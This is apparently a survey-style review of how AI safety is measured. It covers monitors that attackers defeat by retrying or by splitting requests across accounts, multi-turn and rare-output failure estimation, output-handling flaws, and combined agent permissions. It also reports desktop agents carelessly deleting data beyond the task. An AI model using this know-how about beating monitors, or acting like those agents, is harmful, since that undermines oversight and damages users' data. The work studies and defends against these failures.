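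This advantage shrinks if the attacker can try again. With false blocks limited to 1% of requests, the attacker's success rate in the favourable arrangement rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. Part of that rise comes from how Sun and colleagues count false blocks. Harmless users also try again after a false block, and each further block counts towards the 1% limit. If each harmless user who never gets an answer is counted only once, their formula gives the same trade-off for any number of attempts.

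However, counting differently does not fix a monitor that sometimes lets a necessary piece through. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting the piece, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67%. To prevent this, the monitor must block at least one necessary piece every time it is requested, which also denies that piece to every harmless user the monitor can't distinguish from an attacker.

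The researchers also tested ten policies, including no defence. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On the main test set, the best policy within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. Another policy had exact information about what each request provided and kept one record for all users. It stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. A monitor that could identify who combined the answers, the one fact the other policies lack, would stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

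One of the ten was an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' design, and it blocked nothing at its chosen threshold. This is only weak evidence against the original, because the adapted version gave nearly the same score to every request. The two studies also used different harmless traffic, which matters because, according to the formula, protection burdens harmless users more when more of them want the pieces an attacker needs.

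Sun and colleagues built both the tasks and the harmless requests themselves. There are no public data on how often real users want the same pieces, or how reliably a service can link their accounts, so the percentages are not forecasts for any particular company. The remedies they list include identity checks, payment, rate limits and limited access to tools. These add evidence about who is asking, make further attempts harder, or restrict what people can do with the answers. A shop that delivers to an address and refunds a card already has much more evidence about who is asking than an anonymous chat service does.

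### Risk that grows turn by turn

A conversation can also fail because a single reply is harmful in itself, and each further turn adds another chance of that. If each reply has a 99.9% chance of being safe, independent of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 4.9% over 50 turns (1 − 0.999^50) and about 63% over 1,000.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that each reply in a real conversation depends on all the earlier questions and on the model's own earlier answers. One failure can therefore make the next more likely, and the model may later answer a question it would have refused at the start.

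In 50-turn conversations, an average failure rate of 0.1% per turn can mean that anywhere from 0.1% to 5% of conversations contain a failure. The share is 0.1% if one conversation in 1,000 fails on every turn and the others never fail, and 5% if no conversation fails more than once. If turns fail independently, the share is 4.9%, so assuming independence is rather cautious if the average covers all turns. Measuring only the first turn and assuming that later turns are equally safe is a larger error.

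In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) found that models gave unsafe medical guidance more often in reply to ordinary follow-up questions than in their first replies. They tested eight models on 500 scenarios. In each, a user describes serious symptoms, says they plan to treat them without a doctor and asks about medication. The user then asks two follow-up questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies.

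If turns were independent and all had the first-turn rate of unsafe replies, the expected share of conversations with an unsafe reply would be 60%. Using the three measured rates instead raises it to 87%. The actual share was 71.6%, lower than 87% because failures clustered in some conversations. Some of the clustering comes from pooling models that differ greatly. When the first reply was safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave unsafe guidance later in 96.2% of conversations, while Grok 4.3 did so in only 24.4%.

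Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, does not assume that the turns are independent. At each turn, it counts failures only among conversations that have not yet failed. In Jamil and Schmitt's data, the failure rates at the three turns were about 26%, 54% and 17%. The third rate is low because most of the conversations that were going to fail had already failed. The chance of getting through all three turns is 0.74 × 0.46 × 0.83, or 28%, which agrees with the 72% of conversations that failed.

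*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this method over ten turns to compare a model before and after safety training. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival models to inconsistent answers rather than harmful ones, and also finds that the risk changes during a conversation.

Multiplying the safety rates for each turn is correct if each rate takes into account what has already happened. If a turn is at least 99.9% safe after every possible safe history, the chance of a failure within 50 turns is at most 4.9%, even if the turns depend on one another. Li and colleagues prove that if the failure rate is at least 0.1% at every turn before the first failure, that chance is at least 4.9%. But a tester can't check every history and can only measure an average over some of them.

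### Sampling conversations from a graph

Researchers have tried to bound the risk of whole conversations either by sampling conversations or by certifying the worst case within a limited range. Both methods count a conversation as failed if any single reply is harmful, so neither covers harm that arises only when permitted answers are combined.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) take the sampling approach in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, with a method they call C3LLM. Their main tests cover 68 harmful goals. For each goal, they had language models write related but milder questions and kept 100. They arranged these in a graph, linking questions that are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. Each conversation consists of five different questions. Some sampling rules follow the links, one picks questions at random, and one takes the tested model's refusals into account. For each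 goal and rule, the researchers drew 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply gave away the harmful information.

They turned each count into a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of failure probabilities reasonably compatible with that count. At the lower end, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, a count at least as low would be equally rare. The interval runs from 0 to 7.1% if none of the 50 conversations fails, and from 73% to 94% if 43 fail.

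The table gives the median lower and upper limits over all goals in a category, for a rule that follows links and may end on any question:

| Model | Chemical and biological goals | Cybercrime goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 12.3–37.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2–29.1% | 22.9–50.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6–35.9% | 26.4–54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.1–49.8% | 47.2–75.3% |
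| Mistral Large | 31.8–60.7% | 40.3–69.1% |

Risk was highest under the rule that picked questions at random and added text to some of them meant to weaken refusals. Under that rule, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime goals was 72.1% to 93.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova Premier's low figures largely to built-in checks that often block unsafe content, so those figures partly reflect guardrails.

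Each interval applies only to five-question conversations that one rule draws from 100 prepared questions about one goal. It does not cover a shop's customers, who mostly ask about other things. It also does not limit what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker would choose the questions that work best rather than draw them at random. An upper limit of 10.6% applies to the average over all the sequences the rule can produce, and some of those sequences might fail every time. The interval also does not account for GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge.

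The results also depend on each conversation having five questions. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of questions for one goal, longer conversations generally raised the risk for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. Length made little difference for gpt-oss, or for Mistral, which already failed often in short conversations.

### Certifying the worst case with modes

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, aim for a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that every reply is safe, even when an adversary reacts to the conversation so far. At each turn, the adversary may change up to five characters of a reference message.

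The simplest bound takes the lowest safety probability of any turn and raises it to the power of the number of turns. It soon becomes too low to be useful, since 95% per turn gives 60% over ten turns and 36% over 20. Liu and colleagues improve on it by grouping conversations by content. They converted 500 safe conversations into vectors that represent their content and grouped these into four clusters, called modes. They assume that most conversations stay in one mode for a while, and that moving between modes is riskier than staying. They estimated the probability that a turn is safe and stays in its mode, for each mode, and the probability that a turn is safe when it moves between modes, for each possible move. An algorithm then finds the sequence of modes for which the product of these probabilities is lowest.

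In the paper's numerical example, a conversation has 20 turns, three of which move to another mode. If each turn within a mode has a 98% chance of being safe and each move has a 70% chance, the bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or 24%. Using the example's lowest probability of 90% for every turn gives 12%. The full certificate also uses an estimate of how often the conversation is still safe after a turn and not much closer to the unsafe region.

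| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Safe in trials, 5 turns | Safe in trials, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 32% | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 28% | 74% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 22% | 65% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 13% | 55% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 28% | 8% | 46% | 30% |

Even the best result allows for a failure in 45% of five-turn conversations. In trials where the conversations grew steadily more harmful, all the models did better than their certified bounds. But each figure comes from 100 trials that followed prepared templates, so they are weak evidence about the worst case.

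The formal guarantee covers only conversations in which every message is within five character edits of a reference message. Liu and colleagues say it does not cover attacks that rely on the meaning of messages. They also note that the modes come from safe conversations and may not cover the states an adversary would reach. A detector based mainly on lists of phrases classified which replies were safe, so its errors also affect the guarantee.

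The proof requires the lowest safety probability anywhere in a mode, but the estimates come from 100 samples per mode, which can easily miss a rare bad state. If the shop used its own common questions as reference messages, the certificate would cover customers who mistype those questions but not customers who ask the same thing in other words.

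## What does the randomness of the model's output add?

Even if the shop keeps the message, the earlier conversation and its own instructions the same, the model may give a safe reply 999 times and a harmful one once, because each reply is sampled at random.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of an input as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows a particular behaviour. For harmful behaviour, this is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all possible replies x, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives reply x, and h(x) is 1 if that reply is harmful and 0 otherwise.

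A single test shows only whether one reply was harmful. A message with an elicitation probability of 10% passes such a test nine times in ten. If the shop initially thinks the probability is equally likely to be zero or 10%, one pass lowers the chance that it is 10% only from 50% to 47%.

### Repeating the same request

If the replies are independent and r is the elicitation probability, the chance of at least one harmful reply to n identical requests is

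1 − (1 − r)^n

If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in a million requests is 63%. The expected number of harmful replies is one, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The chance of at least one reaches 95% after about three million requests.

| Elicitation probability | 100 requests | 10,000 requests | 1,000,000 requests |
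|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Ten thousand tests of one message would therefore miss a one-in-a-million reply 99% of the time. The formula applies better to an attacker who keeps sending the same text than to customers, whose messages differ. Repetition doesn't help that attacker against an input filter that always gives the same text the same score, but it can help against an output filter, which has to score a new reply each time.

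In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues measured how much repetition matters. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection, with no attempt to disguise them, to five open models that had safety training but no guardrails. They compared one greedy reply per request with 10,000 replies sampled at random:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
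|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed.

Taking more samples also gives the judge more chances to mislabel a safe reply. If it wrongly labelled one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful reply after 10,000 samples, even if the model never gave one. The error rate must be much lower than that for most of Olmo-3-7B's replies, because the judge found nothing harmful in about 2.6 million replies to the other 82% of requests. It could still be higher for models that word their refusals differently.

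### Sampling settings and the filter's threshold

The elicitation probability depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1, a reply has a 99% chance of beginning with a refusal and a 1% chance of beginning with a harmful answer. The chance of the harmful opening falls to about 0.01% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 9% at temperature 2.

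Lower temperatures are not always safer. If the probability of the harmful opening is 60% at temperature 1, it rises to 69% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the elicitation probability is either 0 or 1.

Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before each draw. If the shop keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%, the 1% opening never appears. The shop couldn't use a test with that setting to estimate how often the opening appears for users who can turn top-p off.

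*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tests how sampling settings affect refusals, using 876 harmful prompts, four models, four temperatures from 0 to 1, and five random seeds at each temperature. This design can detect differences in average refusal rates across many prompts, but it gives only weak evidence about any single prompt. If a prompt has a 10% chance of eliciting a harmful reply, a set of five replies will include at least one harmful reply only 41% of the time.

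The threshold of an output filter matters in a similar way. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, had a small model continue the opening of a children's story and scored each continuation with a toxicity classifier. In a very large sample, the share of stories at or above each score was:

| Toxicity score | Stories per million |
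|---|---|
| 3 or more | 289 |
| 4 or more | 122 |
| 4.5 or more | 66 |
| 5 or more | 44 |

If the shop counts stories scoring at least 3 as toxic but its filter blocks only those scoring at least 5, the filter stops 44 of 289 toxic stories, so its coverage for this input is 15%. Lowering the blocking threshold to 4 raises coverage to 42%. A tester can measure what gets past a filter by setting h(x) to 1 only for harmful replies that the filter lets through.

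### What plain repetition costs

The obvious way to estimate an elicitation probability is to sample many replies and count the harmful ones. For a small probability r and n samples, the typical relative error is about 1/√(nr), so an error of 10% requires about 100 harmful replies. If the probability is one in a million, that takes about 100 million samples for one input, and about 50 billion for the shop's list of 500 harmful cases.

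Smaller samples leave a wide range of possible values for the true rate of harmful replies. If 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used plain repetition to get accurate figures for checking methods that need less computation. They drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, so that a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about 500 times per prompt. To keep the computation manageable, they used a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and stopped every reply after 50 tokens. They also chose behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or mentioning goblins.

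### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. If q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives reply x, the estimate from k replies is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Each reply x is weighted by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. A harmful reply that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. A tester can calculate both probabilities without sampling the reply again, by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the reply's tokens.

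Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Reply | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | not counted |
| Harmful reply A | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.002% | 30% | 0.000067 |

Suppose ten draws from the altered model give five refusals, reply A twice and reply B three times. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by ten gives 0.01%, the true elicitation probability. Ten draws from the original model would almost certainly show no failures.

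The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. But a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the altered model instead gives reply B half the time and reply A once in 1,000. In 100 draws, there is a 90% chance that A never appears, and the estimate is then about 0.002%, a fifth of the true value. If A appears once, the estimate is about 0.08%, eight times the true value. The estimate is usually too low, and the tester can't tell this from the sample.

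Angell and colleagues made their altered models without retraining, by shifting the original model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A stronger shift produces more harmful replies, but these are less like the original model's harmful replies, so the weights vary more. The researchers therefore mixed the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. They chose the best settings using a tenth of the requests, and applied one altered model to all requests.

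With 1,000 samples per request, importance sampling gave estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would show no failure 95% of the time. The method also worked for estimating how often models gave flattery or made-up facts in reply to harmless questions, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

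The comparison left out requests that had produced no harmful reply in 10,000 plain samples, so it supports the method only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. The paper also gives much smaller estimates, including 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4, which no feasible number of plain samples could confirm.

An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% for the riskiest wording. For the riskiest wordings, sampling replies and counting the harmful ones gave results that agreed with such estimates.

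### How many draws importance sampling needs

Xun and colleagues give a rule for how many draws an accurate estimate needs under mild conditions, which is roughly

e^D / q

Here q is the share of the altered model's replies that show the behaviour. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the altered model's failures represent the original's. D is zero if both models produce the same failures in the same proportions.

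If half of the altered model's replies are failures, importance sampling takes about 300 draws at a divergence of 5 and about 44,000 at a divergence of 10. By the same rule, plain sampling of a one-in-100,000 behaviour takes about 100,000 draws, so at a divergence of 11 importance sampling would take more draws than plain sampling. Divergence adds up over tokens, so long replies make the problem harder.

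Xun and colleagues tested this on 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with 960 draws per estimate. When the rule required fewer than 960 draws, the median estimate was only 7% too low. In the other cases, the estimates were mostly too low, and the error grew with the number of draws required. When the altered model was the original with an added instruction, the estimates were off by an average factor of 20 to 90, even after a long search for the best instruction.

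An adapted version of Angell and colleagues' approach produced the behaviour in at least one reply in ten, the benchmark's minimum, on only 12 of the 21 combinations. Success depended more on which behaviour was tested than on how rare it was. In a larger set of 108 combinations, shifting the activations always worked for swearing and never for mentions of goblins. A tester might not know in advance whether a particular harm is the kind of behaviour that shifting the activations can produce.

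The most accurate altered models were trained on real examples of the behaviour, but their estimates were still off by a factor of about four on average. Finding and training on those examples took up to about four million model runs per combination, and importance sampling is meant to avoid the need for so many runs.

To calculate the weights, a tester needs the token probabilities of both models. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, because it changes the model's internal activations. A shop that rents a closed model could not use this method, but the model's developer could.

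### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a forum post from 2026, avoid the weights altogether. A rollout is one complete sampled reply. Their method blends the model with a version that refuses far less often. For each possible next token, it combines the scores that the two models assign before they turn scores into probabilities:

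α × original score + (1 − α) × less safe score

The blend is the original model at α = 1 and the less safe one at α = 0. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the rate of harmful compliance is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. They measure the rate where it is high enough to observe, fit a line to its logarithm, and extend the line to α = 1.

Suppose 100 rollouts at α = 0.7 include ten compliant replies, and 100 at α = 0.8 include one. The rate falls tenfold for each step of 0.1, so the line predicts one in 10,000 at α = 1. But the prediction is sensitive to chance. If the second sample had included two compliant replies, the line would predict eight in 10,000. The actual procedure usually has more points to fit because it moves in steps of 0.05, but the extrapolation still multiplies any error in the slope.

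Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection. They kept the prompts that the model never complied with in 100 rollouts and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random prompt with at least one compliance above a random prompt with none. Their method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts and did better than importance sampling.

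The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking prompts, not to estimating their probabilities accurately. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. The comparison also used importance sampling that drew directly from the less safe model, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues used, so the result does not show that extrapolation beats their version.

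The method needs a less safe version of the same model and the scores of both models at every token. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is an observation and may not hold elsewhere. If the curve bends downwards near the original model, the estimate will be too high, and if it flattens out, the estimate will be too low.

### Dividing a rare event into steps

A third approach samples only from the original model but puts more effort into replies that look as if they may become harmful. Liu and colleagues pause the model at set points, group the partial replies by how they look so far, then copy some and drop others. They keep the estimate correct by assigning each partial reply a share of the total probability.

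Suppose the model has started 100 replies, each with a share of 1%, and two look dangerous. The program replaces these two with 50 copies that divide their 2% equally, so each copy has 0.04%. It also reduces the other 98 replies to 50, which divide the remaining 98%. The model then continues all 100 replies with fresh sampling. If five of the dangerous copies and none of the others end in harm, the estimate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

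Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the replies. Poor grouping only makes it less precise. In one test with stories, the true probability was about one in 80,000, and each run used 14,336 samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story are a poor guide to how it will end. Grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by the score was up to about twice as efficient as plain sampling. For the best versions, the average estimate over 40 runs was within 5% of the true value, but estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability itself.

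They also compared methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The estimates in the last two columns are averages of five runs with 1,024 samples each:

| Kind of request | 10,000 plain samples | Angell and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

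Liu and colleagues' method came closer in all three rows. But these harms are common enough that plain sampling would have done about as well. The average of five plain runs of the same size would typically be within about 9%, 7% and 28% of the true values, while the method's estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%.

The method has a clearer advantage over importance sampling when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues set up both methods to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate the share scoring at least 3. Importance sampling gave an estimate 58% too low, because its altered model concentrated on the most toxic stories. The versions of the other method that used internal activations were off by about 2% or less. A shop that lowers its filter's threshold would need new samples for importance sampling but could reuse the old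 ones for the other method.

Grouping by activations requires access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to models whose internals the tester cannot see. It defines a series of increasingly severe events and estimates the probability of reaching each one from the one before. A one-in-a-million event might then be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability. The six estimates are multiplied together, so if each is 20% too low, the result is 74% too low.

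### Random inputs and fixed replies

In an earlier and more formal version of the problem, the input is random and the model responds to each input in one fixed way. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A tester specifies a probability distribution over inputs and estimates the probability that an input drawn from it leads to a particular output, when that probability is too small to estimate by plain sampling.

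Wu and Hilton used models with only one, two or four layers. The models were transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of computer code. The event occurred when the model ranked one chosen token as the most likely to come next. For each distribution and model, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs.

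Wu and Hilton tested two forms of importance sampling, both of which search for inputs that make the chosen token more likely. These methods work only if the search succeeds. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but anyone can easily estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random.

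Their alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the failure. One version records the model's final activations for many inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent, and its estimates are biased if they are not.

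Both forms of importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than plain sampling. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which Wu and Hilton's measure of error cannot handle. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a tester with a real model would not have. The setting also differs greatly from that of a shop assistant, whose harmful replies contain many tokens and whose customers don't type random strings.

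*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a measure of error that accepts zeros and lets the tester decide how heavily to penalise estimates that are too low. The paper also tests a new method that moves through the space of activations in steps towards the rare event. When errors in both directions counted about equally, the new method beat the older extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a tester looking for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that overestimates, while a tester who needs to avoid false alarms may prefer the less biased method.

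## Why can an output that passed every check still do harm?

The calculations in the previous section gave each reply a fixed value, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A fixed value works for dangerous instructions, which are harmful whoever reads them, but it works less well for the shop, where the same reply can be harmless in one program and expensive in another.

Suppose the assistant writes this note:

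`Refund for O'Brien: <b>1.500</b> euros`

What happens next depends on the downstream component that receives it:

| Receiver | What it does with the note |
|---|---|
| Chat window for plain text | Shows every character as written |
| Browser | Treats `<b>` as a command and shows the number in bold |
| Database query made by pasting in the note | Treats the apostrophe as the end of the text, and what follows as part of the query |
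| Payment program with English number settings | Pays €1.50 |
| Payment program with German number settings | Pays €1,500 |

A browser can follow a command in text to make type bold, which is harmless, but it follows other commands in the same way, including commands that run a program on the page. An apostrophe in text inserted into a database query will usually just cause an error, but an attacker who can influence the text may be able to change what the query does.

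A difference in number settings can let an excessive refund past a guardrail, even without an attacker. If a shop's AI writes a refund of "€1.500" for a €40 order, an output filter with English settings reads it as €1.50 and lets it pass. A payment program with German settings then pays €1,500. Both programs work as their makers intended, and testing each separately would find nothing wrong.

### Improper output handling

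The usual name for this kind of flaw is improper output handling. OWASP, a community project that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, defines it in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025) as a failure to validate and clean a model's output sufficiently before passing it to other components. Because users influence the output through their prompts, OWASP compares the flaw to giving users indirect access to whatever those components can do.

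*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 studies, traces the flaw to a much older weakness, in which one program sends text to another without marking which characters to treat only as text. In one example, a bank's chatbot replies with formatted web content. If the bank does not clean the replies, a customer's browser may run part of one as a program and expose the customer's logged-in session. In older web applications, an attacker had to supply the harmful text directly, but an attacker can now get a language model to write it, so it may never appear in the input that a filter checks.

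The usual remedy is encoding, which replaces characters that the receiver would treat as commands with codes for the same characters. OWASP recommends choosing the encoding according to where the text will go, such as a web page. For databases, it recommends parameterized queries, which send the text separately from the command. Encoding for the wrong receiver may give no protection and can spoil the text, so that a customer gets a plain-text email addressed to "O&amp;#39;Brien". A single output filter placed directly after the model therefore cannot prepare a reply for every receiver unless it knows where the reply is going. Encoding also doesn't resolve ambiguous values such as "1.500", which can mean one and a half or fifteen hundred.

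Encoding also doesn't help when the output is a valid command that the receiver is supposed to carry out. In one of OWASP's scenarios, users chat with a model to write database queries, and one asks for a query that deletes every table. If nothing checks the query, the database deletes them. The query would fail if it ran under a read-only account, so the harm depends on the receiver's permissions as well as on the output.

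MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, says in an entry reproduced by CVE Find that the impact of unchecked output depends on what the model's tools can access. It advises developers to run the model's part of the system without special privileges.

It is hard to tell how common such flaws are. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three vulnerabilities in MITRE's category, including a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that became public in November 2025. But MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages using the category to label real vulnerabilities, so many cases are probably recorded under older categories.

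OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks still includes improper output handling, though SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* names it last. Excessive agency, or giving a system too much access or freedom, is third. The two risks overlap because a badly handled output can do only what its receiver has permission to do.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Limiting each component's permissions may still not be enough, because permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the shop uses one agent that can change the card on an order but cannot pay out money, and another that can refund money to the card on an order but cannot change the card. Neither agent can send a refund to a stranger's card by itself, but it can happen if the first agent changes the card before the second issues the refund.

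Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe set when combined. In the paper's formal model, some capabilities are forbidden, and each rule states that anyone who has all the capabilities in one group also gets those in another. A set is safe if someone who starts with it never has a forbidden capability, however many times they apply the rules.

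The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule. For the shop, let u₁ be changing the card on an order, u₂ refunding the card on an order, and f sending a refund to a stranger's card. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so the account agent is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so the refund agent is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two together are unsafe.

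Even a perfect test of each agent separately would miss this. The example depends on a rule with two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, a tester could trace f back to a single starting capability, and the agent with that capability would have been unsafe on its own.

The attacks described earlier, which were split across several accounts, also combine harmless pieces. But here both agents belong to the shop, so the shop can at least find out what each can do.

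The theorem assumes that the tester knows all the rules and everything that is forbidden. It also assumes that rules always work, that capabilities are never used up, and that each agent can use the other's capabilities. But in a real shop, a full refund uses up the amount still refundable on an order. And if the payment system blocks refunds for a day after a card change, the two agents can reach f on Tuesday but not on Monday. Spera's model has no clock or account balance, so it cannot represent either restriction directly.

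One counterexample is enough to show that a system can be unsafe even though every component passed its test. A company that approves its tools one at a time is assuming that tools that pass separately are also safe together. A critic could call Spera's example trivial, because it includes a rule that two capabilities together produce the forbidden result and then concludes that they do. Spera says that the example is deliberately minimal and that the underlying mathematical fact is not new. Logicians have long known it, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine limited permissions. The theorem also doesn't show how often real components combine in this way.

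Spera also examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier results at once. This shows that joint conditions are common in ordinary work, such as a booking that needs both a price and a visa check, but the figure does not measure how many tasks could have caused harm. In the larger collection, an automatic rule identified the joint conditions, and two human annotators checked only a tenth of the records.

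In the model, removing a capability never makes a safe set unsafe, so a tester needs to list only the smallest unsafe combinations. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include one of these. To check whether a combination belongs on the list, the tester computes its closure, then removes each capability in turn and computes the closure again. The paper's own definition requires only these few quick steps, although Spera classifies the check as computationally hard. Completing the list is harder because there are so many candidates. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in all.

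### Judging one action and protecting a whole task

Whether an output does harm also depends on the state of whatever receives it. "Cancel the customer's order" is a safe instruction when the customer has one open order, but a risky one when there are two. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether guardrails detect such differences when agents operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing.

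In the first part, a guardrail was given the user's instruction, the current screen and one proposed action. It had to classify the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. Human annotators had labelled 324 such actions using the same information. The best guardrail, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% correctly, and GPT 5.1 came second with 63.3%.

For the second part, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan built 45 tasks from ordinary ones that the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete. They changed only the state of the computer, not the instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history. The altered computer also contains history from other sites, which a careless agent deletes too. Every task could still be completed safely.

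| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28 (62.2%) | 17 (37.8%) | – |
| Agent with the best guardrail | 28 (62.2%) | 15 (33.3%) | 2 (4.4%) |

When the guardrail blocked an action, it returned a reason, and the agent could retry up to twice. This turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without the guardrail. With so few changes among 45 tasks, the small improvement could easily be due to chance.

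Despite its average of 79.9%, the guardrail helped little because it correctly classified only half of the 58 actions from the altered tasks. It classified all 49 actions from ordinary runs correctly. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead an agent are also hard for a guardrail to recognise. The guardrail is also given only the current screen, and whatever makes an action unsafe may be elsewhere, such as in a file that nobody has opened.

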